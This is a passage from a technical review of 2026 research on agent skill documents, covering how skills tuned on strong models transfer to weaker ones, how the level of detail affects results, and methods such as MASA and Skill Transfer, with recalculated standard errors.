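Skills can be tuned in the same way. In *SkillAdam* (2026), the agent attempts a batch of tasks, a model proposes an edit to the skill, and the agent repeats the tasks with the new version. The software accepts the edit if at least one measure improves enough and no protected measure falls too far. It also records past problems and attempted fixes, and allows only smaller edits when recent edits have helped some tasks and hurt others.

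The researchers tuned a skill for each of six tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent, then gave the skills unchanged to GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives both models' scores in per cent.

| Task | Mini, no skill | Mini, with skill | GPT-5.5, no skill | GPT-5.5, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from search results | 75.9 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 87.5 |
| Reading document images | 71.4 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 92.3 |
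| Editing spreadsheets | 36.1 | 65.0 | 41.8 | 81.1 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 73.1 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| Reasoning about theorems | 14.7 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 67.7 |
| Questions on US Treasury bulletins | 22.1 | 55.8 | 33.1 | 72.1 |

*SkillAdam* summarises the transfer with a retention ratio, the smaller model's score with the skill divided by the larger model's score with the same skill. The ratio averages 81.3%, but it is a poor measure of how well the skill transferred. With no skill at all, GPT-5.4-mini scores 78% of what GPT-5.5 does, averaged in the same way, so a skill that had no effect on either model would have a ratio of about 78%.

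The skills added an average of 19 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 23 for GPT-5.5, so the weaker model got about four fifths of the benefit. GPT-5.4-mini with a skill beat GPT-5.5 without one on four of the six tasks. It gained less than GPT-5.5 on four tasks, most clearly on theorems, and more on the other two, document images and household tasks. The researchers didn't tune any skills on GPT-5.4-mini, so the smaller gains could reflect a poor fit between the skills and the model, or the weaker model's limits.

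The one clear case of harm came from a skill made by a rival method, SkillOpt. On the household tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.6% to 87.3% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1% to 66.4%.

### How much the direction matters

Only the Navigate results allow a direct estimate. Running a prompt on a model it wasn't tuned for lowered scores by nearly 5 points in either direction, and moving from a stronger model to a weaker one lowered them by a further 0.3 points. A real strong-to-weak effect is still possible, because the results cover only five models and one task, and DeepSeek 1.5B and Llama 8B reacted very differently to the same prompts. But the results give little support to a general rule that strong models' prompts fail on weak ones.

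Knowing which model was stronger would not have been enough to predict the worst strong-to-weak failures, because similar transfers improved scores. The Qwen 32B prompt that lowered DeepSeek 1.5B's score by 19 points helped Llama 8B, which is not much stronger on this task. The household skill from SkillOpt hurt GPT-5.4-mini, but the one from *SkillAdam*, also tuned on GPT-5.5, raised the same model's score by almost 10 points.

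A cleaner experiment would have one author propose a set of prompts. The software would choose one prompt by its score on a strong executor and another by its score on a weak one, and both executors would run both prompts and a plain instruction. With the same author for both prompts, any differences between them would come from the executor used to select them. Repeating this over many pairs of models would show whether weak models lose more than strong ones when they run a prompt chosen on the other model. The experiment should be affordable, since Lesort and colleagues spent only about $800 on tuning and testing for their main chess comparison.

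## The same skills written at three levels of detail

A skill can give the same advice in one line or in a page of numbered steps, and it is not obvious which suits a weaker model better. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* says that a skill that works perfectly for Opus, a large model, "might need more detail for Haiku", a small one. It recommends testing a skill on every model that will use it, to check that it gives Haiku enough guidance and doesn't over-explain for Opus. It adds that the right level of detail also depends on the task. A database migration needs an exact script because a wrong step can do damage, while a code review needs only general direction.

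Less detail may also help a small model, because more detail usually means more instructions, and weaker models tend to follow fewer at once.

### One principle, three versions

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, tried to settle the question by varying how detailed the skills were while keeping the underlying principles fixed. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands to find household objects and then clean, heat, cool or move them. An existing skill library served as the moderate version, and they rewrote it to make a concise version and a detailed one. The table shows how the wording of one principle, on searching a room, changed between versions.

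| Level | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Concise | "Search all surfaces and containers once before revisiting." |
| Moderate | The same rule, plus advice to try unopened or unseen places first and a note on when the rule applies |
| Detailed | Six numbered steps with the exact commands to type, a worked example of looking for a mug, and an order never to skip the search |

The concise version is 8 words long and the detailed one about 170. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, with its best result in bold. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

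| Executor | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | **20.0** | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | **32.1** | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | **47.5** |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | **42.9** |
| Gemma3 4B | 10.7 | **12.1** | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 7.9 | **15.7** | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3 27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | **44.3** |

Yu and colleagues conclude that each model has its own best level of detail and that no simple rule predicts it. Small models don't consistently need more or less detail.

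### Which differences are larger than chance

The paper gives no margins of error, but its results for each type of task make it possible to work out how many attempts lie behind each percentage. For Qwen3 8B, 32.1% with no skill is 45 successes in 140 attempts, and 25.0% with moderate skills is 35 in 140. The standard error measures how much such a difference would vary from one repeat of the experiment to the next:

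standard error = √(0.321 × 0.679 ÷ 140 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 140) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 points

The drop of 7.1 points is only 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as real. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 3. The table shows the same calculation for the other main comparisons.

| Comparison with no skill | Difference in points | Standard errors |
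|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, moderate | +2.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, moderate | −7.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, detailed | −15.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, detailed | +9.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, detailed | +6.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma3 4B, detailed | −10.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemma3 12B, concise | +7.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma3 27B, detailed | +22.9 | 4.2 |

Detailed skills clearly hurt Qwen3 8B and Gemma3 4B and clearly helped Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 12B result is weak, because about two of the 42 pairwise comparisons across the seven models should pass the 2-standard-error mark by chance. Gemma3 12B's better performance with concise skills than with detailed ones depends on a single attempt, and Qwen3 4B's better performance with moderate skills than with none depends on four.

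The Qwen columns also don't all cover the same set of attempts. The concise and detailed percentages fit 280 attempts, with a different mix of tasks from the 140 attempts in the other two columns. Adjusting for the mix moves Qwen3 8B's detailed score only from 17.1% to 16.5%, so the clearest Qwen result barely changes.

The concise and detailed columns are the fairest pair to compare because they share the same mix within each family. All four models with 12 billion weights or fewer did worse with detailed skills than with concise ones, while all three larger models did better. Only three of the seven differences (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma3 4B) exceed 2 standard errors. Even so, the results follow a clearer pattern than Yu and colleagues suggest, and they go against the idea that small models need more detail.

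How much a model gains from detailed skills seems to depend more on its size than on its ability at the game. With no skill, Gemma3 27B scored 11 points below Qwen3 8B, yet it gained the most from detailed skills. One possible reason is that following long instructions is a separate ability from playing the game well, and that larger models have more of it.

Gemma3 4B's score of zero probably has a different cause. It completed 6 of 15 tasks that involved looking at an object under a lamp when it had no skill, and none when it had detailed skills. A drop to zero suggests that the long text disrupted something basic, such as the model's ability to produce valid commands, but Yu and colleagues don't explain the result.

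### Easy tasks suffer most

With moderate skills, Qwen3 8B did worse overall, but it lost heavily on only the simplest type of task, finding an object and putting it somewhere, and improved on others. Its successes on the simplest type fell from 19 to 6 out of 35, a drop of 3.5 standard errors. Over the same 140 attempts, it gained four successes on heating tasks and three on cleaning tasks. With detailed skills, its success rate on the simplest type fell further, from 17% to 6.5%.

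The skills seem to have displaced a simpler approach that often worked. When Yu and colleagues read the trajectories, they found that the model often solved tasks in a few direct actions when it had no skill, but explored and deliberated more than it needed to when it had skills. For example, a model doesn't need a long search procedure to find a mug in plain view.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, found a similar pattern in web development. They gave 31 public skills to four models working through projects of 20 tasks each. A relevant skill lowered the share of tasks passed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, and by 4.0 to 10.7 points on tasks rated easy. Their explanation is that a skill can make a model keep the same choices, such as the text on a button, when it would otherwise vary them on its second attempt.

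They also tested an irrelevant skill of the same length, a control that the ALFWorld experiment lacks. It lowered scores by 3.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 for Qwen3 Coder 30B. For Qwen, that drop was about as large as the one from the relevant skill, or larger. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost less than a point. Extra text can therefore hurt some models whatever it contains. In ALFWorld, the detailed skills may have hurt the small models through their length, their content or both.

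One of Yang and Fan's results suggests that more detail helps weaker models. They removed the example code from the skill in five pairings of skill and project where the skill had helped. The code had added 4.2 points for the three weaker models but had hurt Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest. However, five pairings chosen for their good results are a small and unusual sample.

More detail can also make mistakes in a skill more harmful. All three versions of the ALFWorld heating skill include a step for putting the object in the microwave, and the detailed version adds a warning that heating will fail without it. But *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes software that used successful runs to compile a skill for cooling objects in the same game, and that skill has no step for putting the object in the appliance or taking it out. The agent opens the appliance, cools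 the object and carries it away. If heating works the same way, the detailed skill presented unnecessary steps as essential.

The cooling skill is quite detailed, with eight numbered steps and the expected result of most of them. Skills like it, compiled from a small model's runs, improved performance in the game about as much as, or more than, earlier methods that repeatedly train a model on its own runs. The experiment had a different set-up, and Chalef and colleagues work for Zep AI, which sells the service. But their result suggests that step-by-step instructions can help even a small model when the steps come from successful runs.

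### Rewriting skills for one model

Yu and colleagues propose to fit each library of skills to its executor by trial and error. Their method, MASA (short for Model-Aware Skill Alignment), uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the author model and leaves the executor's weights alone. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write a profile of the executor. It covers the model's size and training, the strengths its developer lists, and weaknesses that the author model identifies from trial runs.
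2. The executor attempts tasks with the current general skills, which apply to every task. The author model studies the failures and rewrites the skills to suit the profile. The software keeps the new version only if it scores better, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.
3. The author model then rewrites the skills for each of the six types of task. The software keeps a tree of versions, so it can return to an earlier one and try a different change.

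The score is the success rate minus a penalty for commands that change nothing in the game. To choose which version to rewrite next, the software picks the one with the highest value of

average score + 1.4 × √(ln(visits to parent version) ÷ visits to this version)

The first term favours versions that have done well, and the second favours versions the search has rarely tried. The table compares results on tasks kept out of the search.

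| Executor | No skill | Original skills | One rewrite by the author model | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |

Qwen3 8B had 45 successes with no skill and 81 with the skill rewritten through search, a gain of 4.5 standard errors. A single rewrite, made with the same profile but no search, led to slightly fewer successes than no skill, so the gain depended on the testing done during the search. The smallest model benefited less. It had only six more successes with the searched skill than with the single rewrite, a difference that could be chance.

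The search takes a lot of computation. It runs ten rounds for each of six types of task and scores each new version with 100 attempts, which comes to 6,000 attempts for one executor, not counting the first stage. At around 30 commands per attempt, the executor has to produce about 180,000 commands. This second stage was also the more important one for Qwen3 8B, whose score fell from 57.9% to 32.9% when a single rewrite replaced the task skills found by the search. The method also needs a task that software can score automatically.

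To avoid repeating the search, Yu and colleagues trained a 4B model on its results to rewrite skills in one pass. They tested the model on three types of household task left out of its training. When it was trained only on shopping and web search, its rewrites beat the single rewrite by 1.5 to 3.0 points for all four executors. But the test had only 68 attempts, so each gain is one or two more successes. Adding other household tasks to the training raised the gains to between 7 and 13 points for the three larger executors. Even the largest of these gains is only about 1.6 standard errors.

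MASA's search changed the advice itself, so its success doesn't show that level of detail was the original problem. Under the final skills for WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 4B model should leave a product if the exact colour is missing, because it tended to guess, while the 8B model should buy the closest match for partial credit, because it gave up too easily. The usual ranking of the models was also reversed in WebShop. With no skill, the 4B model completed 23.0% of the tasks and the 14B model 2.8%, because the 14B model wrote long passages of reasoning before nearly every action and ran out of steps. MASA raised the 14B model's completion rate to 29.2%.

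Running the skills developed for one model on the others would directly test whether skills need to fit the model that executes them. Yu and colleagues used such swaps to create training examples for their rewriting model but report no scores for the swaps.

### Short skills and shortened skills

The largest set of results on skill length comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks in areas such as finance, science and software. Each combination ran with and without skills that people had written and checked. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The table groups the tasks by the length of their skill documentation. The last column shows the share of failures that the skills fixed.

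| Documentation | Tasks | No skill | With skills | Gain | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 19.0 | 30% |
| Standard | 22 | 19.8 | 41.2 | 21.5 | 27% |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3 | 53.8 | 14.5 | 24% |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 0.7 | 1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation. The evidence for the steepest drop is thin, because only five tasks had comprehensive documentation. The groups also contain different tasks, and the longer skills may have been paired with problems that instructions do less to solve, so the comparison can't show that shortening a given skill would improve it.

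Xu and Wu (2026) tested that more directly in two experiments on SkillsBench tasks, reported in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*. In the first, they rewrote the skills for 30 tasks either as general principles or as step-by-step checklists. GPT-5.5 passed 58.0% of its attempts with principles and 58.7% with checklists. The weaker DeepSeek V4-Flash passed 52.0% with principles and 45.3% with checklists. DeepSeek's lower score with checklists fits the ALFWorld pattern, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 14.7 points to a gain of 0.7. Having any version of the skill raised each model's pass rate by at least 18 points, far more than the difference between versions.

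In the second experiment, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, shortened the skills for 40 tasks and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 26.7% of its attempts with no skill and 42.5% with the original skills. When a program shortened the skills by about a fifth by deleting sentences, the model passed 44.2%. When GPT-5.5 condensed the skills in its own words, the pass rate fell to 37.5% with plain text and 29.2% with labelled sections. The 13.3-point drop from the original skills to the labelled sections is large, but it narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for eight comparisons. Xu and Wu suspect that the rewrites dropped details whose value becomes clear only during the task.

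Shortening the skill did not save money either, because the skill is a small part of what an agent reads and providers charge much less for text that repeats from one step to the next. Every shortened version cost slightly more per task than the original. An author therefore has little reason to condense a good skill for a small model, and some reason not to let a strong model paraphrase it.

### How much a weaker model gains

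SkillsBench shows no steady relationship between a model's strength and its benefit from skills. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, with its pass rate rising from 16.0% to 20.1%. But Grok 4.3 gained 18.8 points from a starting rate of 22.8%, while GPT-5.5, in the same agent software, gained 15.8 points from 51.5%. With skills, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them.

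These gains depend on a close match between skill and task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed the purpose-written skills and had agents search 34,000 public ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored only 3.0 points higher than it did without skills, while two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower. They infer that weaker models are worse at ignoring unsuitable skills, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

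Even the purpose-written skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found three recurring reasons in the trajectories. Some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, some replaced a better method that the agent would otherwise have used, and some relied on tools that the agent couldn't debug. They recommend that skill writers state when a skill applies and include a simpler method to fall back on.

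Unnecessary steps can also waste time and tokens when the agent succeeds. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 182 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task but a skill more than doubled its running time or token use. Excessive procedure caused 114 of these cases, most often through needless checking, and the extra text itself caused 46. An author adding detail for a weak model is therefore safer explaining a necessary step than adding another compulsory one.

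## Skills that work for a strong agent, repaired for a weak one

A skill that helps a strong agent can harm a weak one. Lan and colleagues suspect that this happens because the skill leaves out necessary steps, such as inspecting the materials and checking the result, that only the strong agent takes without being told. Their method, Skill Transfer, compares the two agents' trajectories on the same tasks and writes the missing steps into the skill.

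Lan and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks. SpreadsheetBench (200 test tasks) contains requests from online forums, such as to insert a formula or filter the rows of a workbook. OfficeQA (70 tasks) involves calculations from figures in old US Treasury bulletins. In DABench (150 tasks), the agent writes code to answer questions about tables of data.

Anthropic published the original spreadsheet skill, and outside developers published the other original skills. There is no evidence that a strong model wrote any of them, so the experiment is about skills that suit strong agents, not about how well strong models write.

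### Harm from the original skills

The strong agents did slightly better with the original skills. GPT-5.4 rose from 59.0% to 67.5% on spreadsheets, from 52.9% to 57.1% on Treasury questions, and from 82.0% to 86.0% on data analysis. Qwen3.5 122B gained 4.5 points on spreadsheets and 1.3 on data analysis. The weak agents did worse in six of eight settings, as the table of pass rates shows.

| Task | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Change in points | Standard errors |
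|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | +10.0 | 2.5 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | −8.5 | 1.7 |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5 4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | −6.5 | 1.7 |
| Treasury questions | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | −8.5 | 1.5 |
| Treasury questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | −7.1 | 1.1 |
| Data analysis | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | −6.0 | 1.2 |
| Data analysis | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | +4.0 | 0.9 |
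| Data analysis | Qwen3.5 2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | −12.0 | 3.1 |

Lan and colleagues give no margins of error, so the last column uses the same calculation as the ALFWorld results. Only the loss for Qwen3.5 2B is clearly larger than chance would explain. The drop from 48.0% to 39.5% for GPT-5.4-mini is suggestive at most. Across all eight settings, the weak agents solved 455 of 1,190 tasks with no skill and 413 with the original skills, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors. This makes the evidence for some overall harm stronger than the evidence for most of the individual losses.

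Even these standard errors may be slightly too small. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that it understates the uncertainty of small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. However, each agent attempted the same tasks with and without the skill, so a task-by-task comparison might detect smaller effects, but Lan and colleagues published only the totals.

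Other experiments suggest that harm is not the usual result. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini gained 11.5 points from the curated skills. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) used SpreadsheetBench itself and gave six models the same skill, which GPT-5.4-mini had distilled from GPT-5.4's runs. All six improved, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. That skill came from runs on the kind of task in the benchmark, whereas Anthropic's is a general reference that also covers things like text colours in financial models.

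### Measuring the distance between two runs

Skill Transfer works as follows:

1. The strong agent attempts 20 practice tasks with the original skill, with up to five tries at each. The method discards any task that it never solves.
2. The weak agent attempts the remaining tasks with the current skill.
3. A model converts each pair of trajectories into two lists of labelled steps.
4. A diagnosing model compares the lists and looks for differences that recur across tasks.
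5. An editing model revises the skill, and the process returns to step 2.

After at most six rounds, the software keeps the version of the skill that gave the weak agent its best score on 30 separate validation tasks. AgentBrew similarly tests a strong model's notes on a weak model before use. The repair method needs at most 330 attempts by the weak agent, far fewer than the 6,000 in MASA's search. But tasks that the strong agent fails can't help improve the skill, because they provide no successful run for comparison.

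In the GPT experiments, GPT-5.4 did the labelling, diagnosis and editing. The strong model therefore wrote the repairs, though it may not have written the original skill.

Each step in a list has one of six roles (setup, execution, validation, recovery, output or other) and a more specific name, such as "formula write or repair". The software then computes the graph edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of matching one list to the other while keeping the steps in order. The costs are:

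| Match | Cost |
|---|---|
| Same role and same name | 0 |
| Same role, different name | 0.5 |
| Different role, same name | 0.75 |
| Different role and different name | 1 |
| Step with no partner | 1 |

To compare runs of different lengths, the software divides the total by the number of steps in both lists:

normalised distance = total cost ÷ (strong agent's steps + weak agent's steps)

Suppose the strong agent inspects a sheet, writes a formula and reads the cells back, while the weak agent writes the formula and checks only that the file exists. The missing inspection adds 1 to the distance between them. The two checks have the same role but different names, so they add 0.5. Dividing the total of 1.5 by the agents' five combined steps gives a normalised distance of 0.30. In Lan and colleagues' own example, each agent takes five steps and the differences total 4.0, so the normalised distance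 is 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.40.

That 0.40 is a larger difference than it looks. Pairing two entirely different steps adds a penalty of 1, while leaving both unpaired adds 2, so the lowest total penalty for matching two five-step runs is at most 5. This makes the highest possible distance between them 0.50, not 1.

The measure also misses differences in quality, because it adds no distance between two steps with the same labels, even if the weak agent did its step badly. This may help explain why, with the original skill, GPT-5.4-mini's average distance from the strong agent on spreadsheets fell from 0.227 to 0.111 but its pass rate fell too. The same happened in four of the six settings where the original skill lowered the score. Some of the extra similarity may come simply from both agents loading the same skill. Still, a weak agent can copy most of a strong agent's procedure and do worse than it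 did with its own.

### Five kinds of gap and one repair

The diagnosing model therefore reads the details of each step as well as the distance. It sorts the differences into five kinds, each with its usual repairs.

| Gap | What the weak agent does | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Omits a type of step or takes it too few times | Require the step and define when it is complete |
| Poorly done step | Takes the step but does it to a lower standard | Sharpen, add or forbid an instruction, or make the agent reject wrong results |
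| Wrong extra step | Takes a step that fails and that the strong agent never took | Forbid the step |
| Different order | Takes the same steps in another order | Change the order |
| Wrong choice of skill | Fails to load a skill that the strong agent used | Rewrite the skill's description |

One repair for GPT-4.1 mini addressed how the agent checked its work. The first round of edits had encouraged it to run a script that recalculates a workbook and reports formula errors. The agent then began to treat a clean report, or some other superficial check, as proof that it had finished. It made this mistake in seven failed practice tasks. In one, it only listed the output file to confirm that it existed. In another, it read back cells D4 to G4 when it should have checked D3 to G3.

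GPT-5.4 classed this as a poorly done step and proposed a stricter rule. The weak agent must reopen the saved workbook twice, first to check the formulas and then to check the values they produce. It must check the cells named in the request, the first and last edited rows, a row in the middle or at an edge, and one cell that should not have changed. The proposed wording also includes a warning that the agent hasn't finished just because the script found no errors or the file was saved.

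If a gap persists after an edit, the method requires a different type of instruction, not a more emphatic version of the old one.

### What the repairs gained

Lan and colleagues compared their method with *EvoSkill* (2026), which also revises skills by analysing failures but doesn't show its editing model a strong agent's run. The table gives pass rates for both methods and the gains from Skill Transfer, with standard errors in brackets.

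| Task | Weak model | *EvoSkill* | Skill Transfer | Gain over original skill | Gain over no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1 mini | 36.5 | 48.5 | +23.0 (4.9) | +33.0 (7.6) |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 51.5 | +12.0 (2.4) | +3.5 (0.7) |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5 4B | 17.0 | 26.0 | +10.5 (2.6) | +4.0 (0.9) |
| Treasury questions | GPT-4.1 mini | 14.3 | 18.6 | +10.0 (1.7) | +1.5 (0.2) |
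| Treasury questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.1 | 30.0 | +15.7 (2.3) | +8.6 (1.2) |
| Data analysis | GPT-4.1 mini | 79.3 | 80.7 | +12.0 (2.4) | +6.0 (1.3) |
| Data analysis | GPT-5.4-mini | 86.0 | 86.0 | +4.7 (1.1) | +8.7 (2.0) |
| Data analysis | Qwen3.5 2B | 13.3 | 22.0 | +14.7 (3.7) | +2.7 (0.6) |

The repaired skills beat the originals in all eight settings, six times by more than 2 standard errors. Compared with using no skill, only GPT-4.1 mini's gain on spreadsheets is clearly larger than chance. The other seven settings together produced 48 more successes in 990 attempts, a gain of about 2.5 standard errors. In one of them, GPT-4.1 mini solved 13 Treasury questions with the repaired skill and 12 without a skill. So in most settings, much of the improvement from repair came from undoing harm done by the original skills.

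Lan and colleagues report that Skill Transfer closed 55% of the distance to GPT-5.4 for GPT-4.1 mini on spreadsheets:

(48.5 − 25.5) ÷ (67.5 − 25.5) = 23 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.55

This calculation starts from the weak agent's score with the original skill and ends at the strong agent's score with that skill. The gap recovered, which uses both models' scores with no skill, is higher in this case:

(48.5 − 15.5) ÷ (59.0 − 15.5) = 33 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 0.76

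For Qwen3.5 2B on data analysis, the choice of method has the opposite effect. The repaired skill closed 22% of the gap by the first method but only 5% by the second, because most of its gain came from reversing the drop in performance that the original skill had caused.

Skill Transfer beat *EvoSkill* in seven settings and tied in the eighth, but only three of its leads reach about 2 standard errors. Comparing a weak agent's failure with a strong agent's success may well help the editor, though these results don't show how much.

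The best evidence that the edits help beyond the benchmark comes from a separate set of 250 questions about tables. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 44.4% with the original spreadsheet skill to 69.2% with the repaired one. GPT-5.4-mini's rose only from 75.6% to 77.6%, which could be chance. Neither model was tested on these questions without a skill, so the original skill may have lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy here too.

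### The strong agent also improved

Lan and colleagues then gave the repaired spreadsheet skills to GPT-5.4. Its pass rate rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the skill adapted for GPT-4.1 mini, and to 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. Since 81.3% of 200 tasks isn't a whole number, that last run may have covered a different number of tasks, but the 13.8-point increase is far too large for rounding to explain.

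They attribute this to the strong agent taking some of the unwritten steps only part of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models given ordinary prompts also often guessed requirements the prompt left out, but did so inconsistently. Writing a step down can make a model take it more reliably, even if the model already takes it some of the time.

The skill adapted for GPT-5.4-mini raised that model's score by 12.0 points and GPT-5.4's by 13.8. The gap between them didn't narrow, so much of the adaptation may have been general improvement of a flawed skill rather than a repair specific to the weaker model. An author who wants to help a weak agent may therefore make some progress by improving the skill for all models.

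Unsuitable skills can also make strong agents fail. Dong and colleagues collected 125 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with a particular skill but passed it with no skill or with another relevant one. In 86 of them, the skill led the agent to omit a required part of the work or get it wrong. The researchers searched for failures, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

### Longer skills that did better

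Lan and colleagues published all the edits to the spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.4-mini. The editing model removed 63 lines and added 79, and many of the new lines are far longer. One step in the original reads "Modify: Add/edit data, formulas, and formatting". Its replacement is a paragraph of about 550 words on merged cells, copied formulas, date columns and many other topics. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate was 12 points higher with this version than with the original, so excessive length can't be the main reason the original hurt performance.

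This result seems to conflict with the ALFWorld experiment, in which the smaller models did worse with detailed skills than with concise ones. That may be because the ALFWorld versions elaborated the same principles for every model, while Skill Transfer added instructions to address mistakes the weak agent had made. GPT-5.4-mini may also handle long instructions better than those models do. Lan and colleagues did not test a shortened version of the repaired skill or one with unrelated text of the same length, either of which would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

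A repaired skill doesn't always have to be longer. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the strong model Kimi K3 write two shorter versions of a spreadsheet skill of about 10,600 characters, cutting one by 23% and the other by 30%. They then gave both versions to Qwen3.6 Flash for a task that involved filling a workbook with formulas. With one version, the agent wrote all 160 formulas, ran the recalculation command and stopped when the computer could not find a program called "python". The other version included instructions to try "python3" in that case and to check the saved workbook against the original data. With that version, the agent recovered from the same error and then found a lookup that was two columns out of place, although the recalculation script had reported no errors. Each version had only one run, and the original skill had already worked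 for this model, but the example shows that an essential step may need very little text.

### Steps the skill had already stated

The hypothesis about unwritten steps explains only some of Lan and colleagues' edits. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, *Xlsx*, already included instructions to recalculate formulas, test a few references and look for errors. It lacked an instruction to reopen the finished workbook and compare the result with the user's request, which is the kind of omission the hypothesis predicts.

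Another edit loosened a rule that always required Excel formulas instead of values calculated in Python. The new version allows fixed values when the user explicitly asks for them, as in at least one SpreadsheetBench request. A weak agent that followed the original rule on that request would fail through displacement, not because the skill left out a step.

Yang and colleagues conclude instead that weak agents often have the right guidance but can't act on it. They picked 103 tasks on which skills helped stronger models much more than weak ones and read the weak agents' trajectories. In 86% of the failed runs, the agent broke a requirement stated in the skill.

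The two accounts are partly compatible. A skill may require a correct total without telling the agent how to check it. If the agent skips the check and gets the total wrong, it breaks a stated requirement because it missed a step the skill never mentioned. The 86% is also hard to interpret without the same figure for strong agents, since a long skill contains so many requirements that almost any failure might break one.

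However, Yang and colleagues recorded where the runs first went wrong and found little sign that missing checks were the main problem. Of the 131 labels they applied to the 103 tasks, only 17 were for inadequate checking. The most common label, applied 51 times, covered agents that misused their tools or stopped before producing anything, and a final check can't help an agent that never produces a file. One small model tried to call functions that its skill described but that didn't exist.

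The researchers' choice of tasks probably exaggerates the harm from skills. Across the full pool of 607 tasks, skills gave every model a small average gain. On the 103 tasks they chose, the small model Gemma 4 E4B fell 8.8 points to 2.9% with the original skills, which implies it scored about 11.7% without them. When the researchers reran the same skills on the same tasks, it scored 10.4%, so most of the apparent loss disappeared.

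### Procedural failure and missing ability

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits procedural failures, in which the weak agent can perform a step but skips it or does it carelessly. It helps much less when the agent lacks the ability. They did not count the failures of each kind. With the repaired skills, GPT-4.1 mini answered only 18.6% of the Treasury questions, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5.4 with the original skills. Missing ability could explain much of that difference, but so could procedural failures that the diagnosing model did not detect.

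Some evidence suggests that procedure is the right target. *Demystifying Agent Skills* compared runs with and without skills and attributed 65.7% of the skill cases to steadier procedure, such as reliable set-up and checking, and only 4.5% to new knowledge. The agents used GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the shares may differ for weak models.

Some failures fall between the two categories. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.6 Flash had a revised skill that covered the whole procedure and passed the task in four of five rounds. In the other round, it corrected its script but never reran it, although the skill clearly stated that step and the model was clearly able to do it. Yang and colleagues also saw agents repeat a command that had failed, stop before writing the file, or follow only the constraint that the revised skill emphasised.

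More instructions are unlikely to fix that kind of unreliability, but the software around the model could rerun the script automatically. To find out which remedy a weak agent needs, a developer could test it several times on the troublesome step alone. If the agent consistently succeeds, the problem is probably in the skill or in how the agent follows a longer procedure. Consistent failure suggests that a script or a stronger model should take over the step.

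## A strong teacher's notes, tested on the weak student before use

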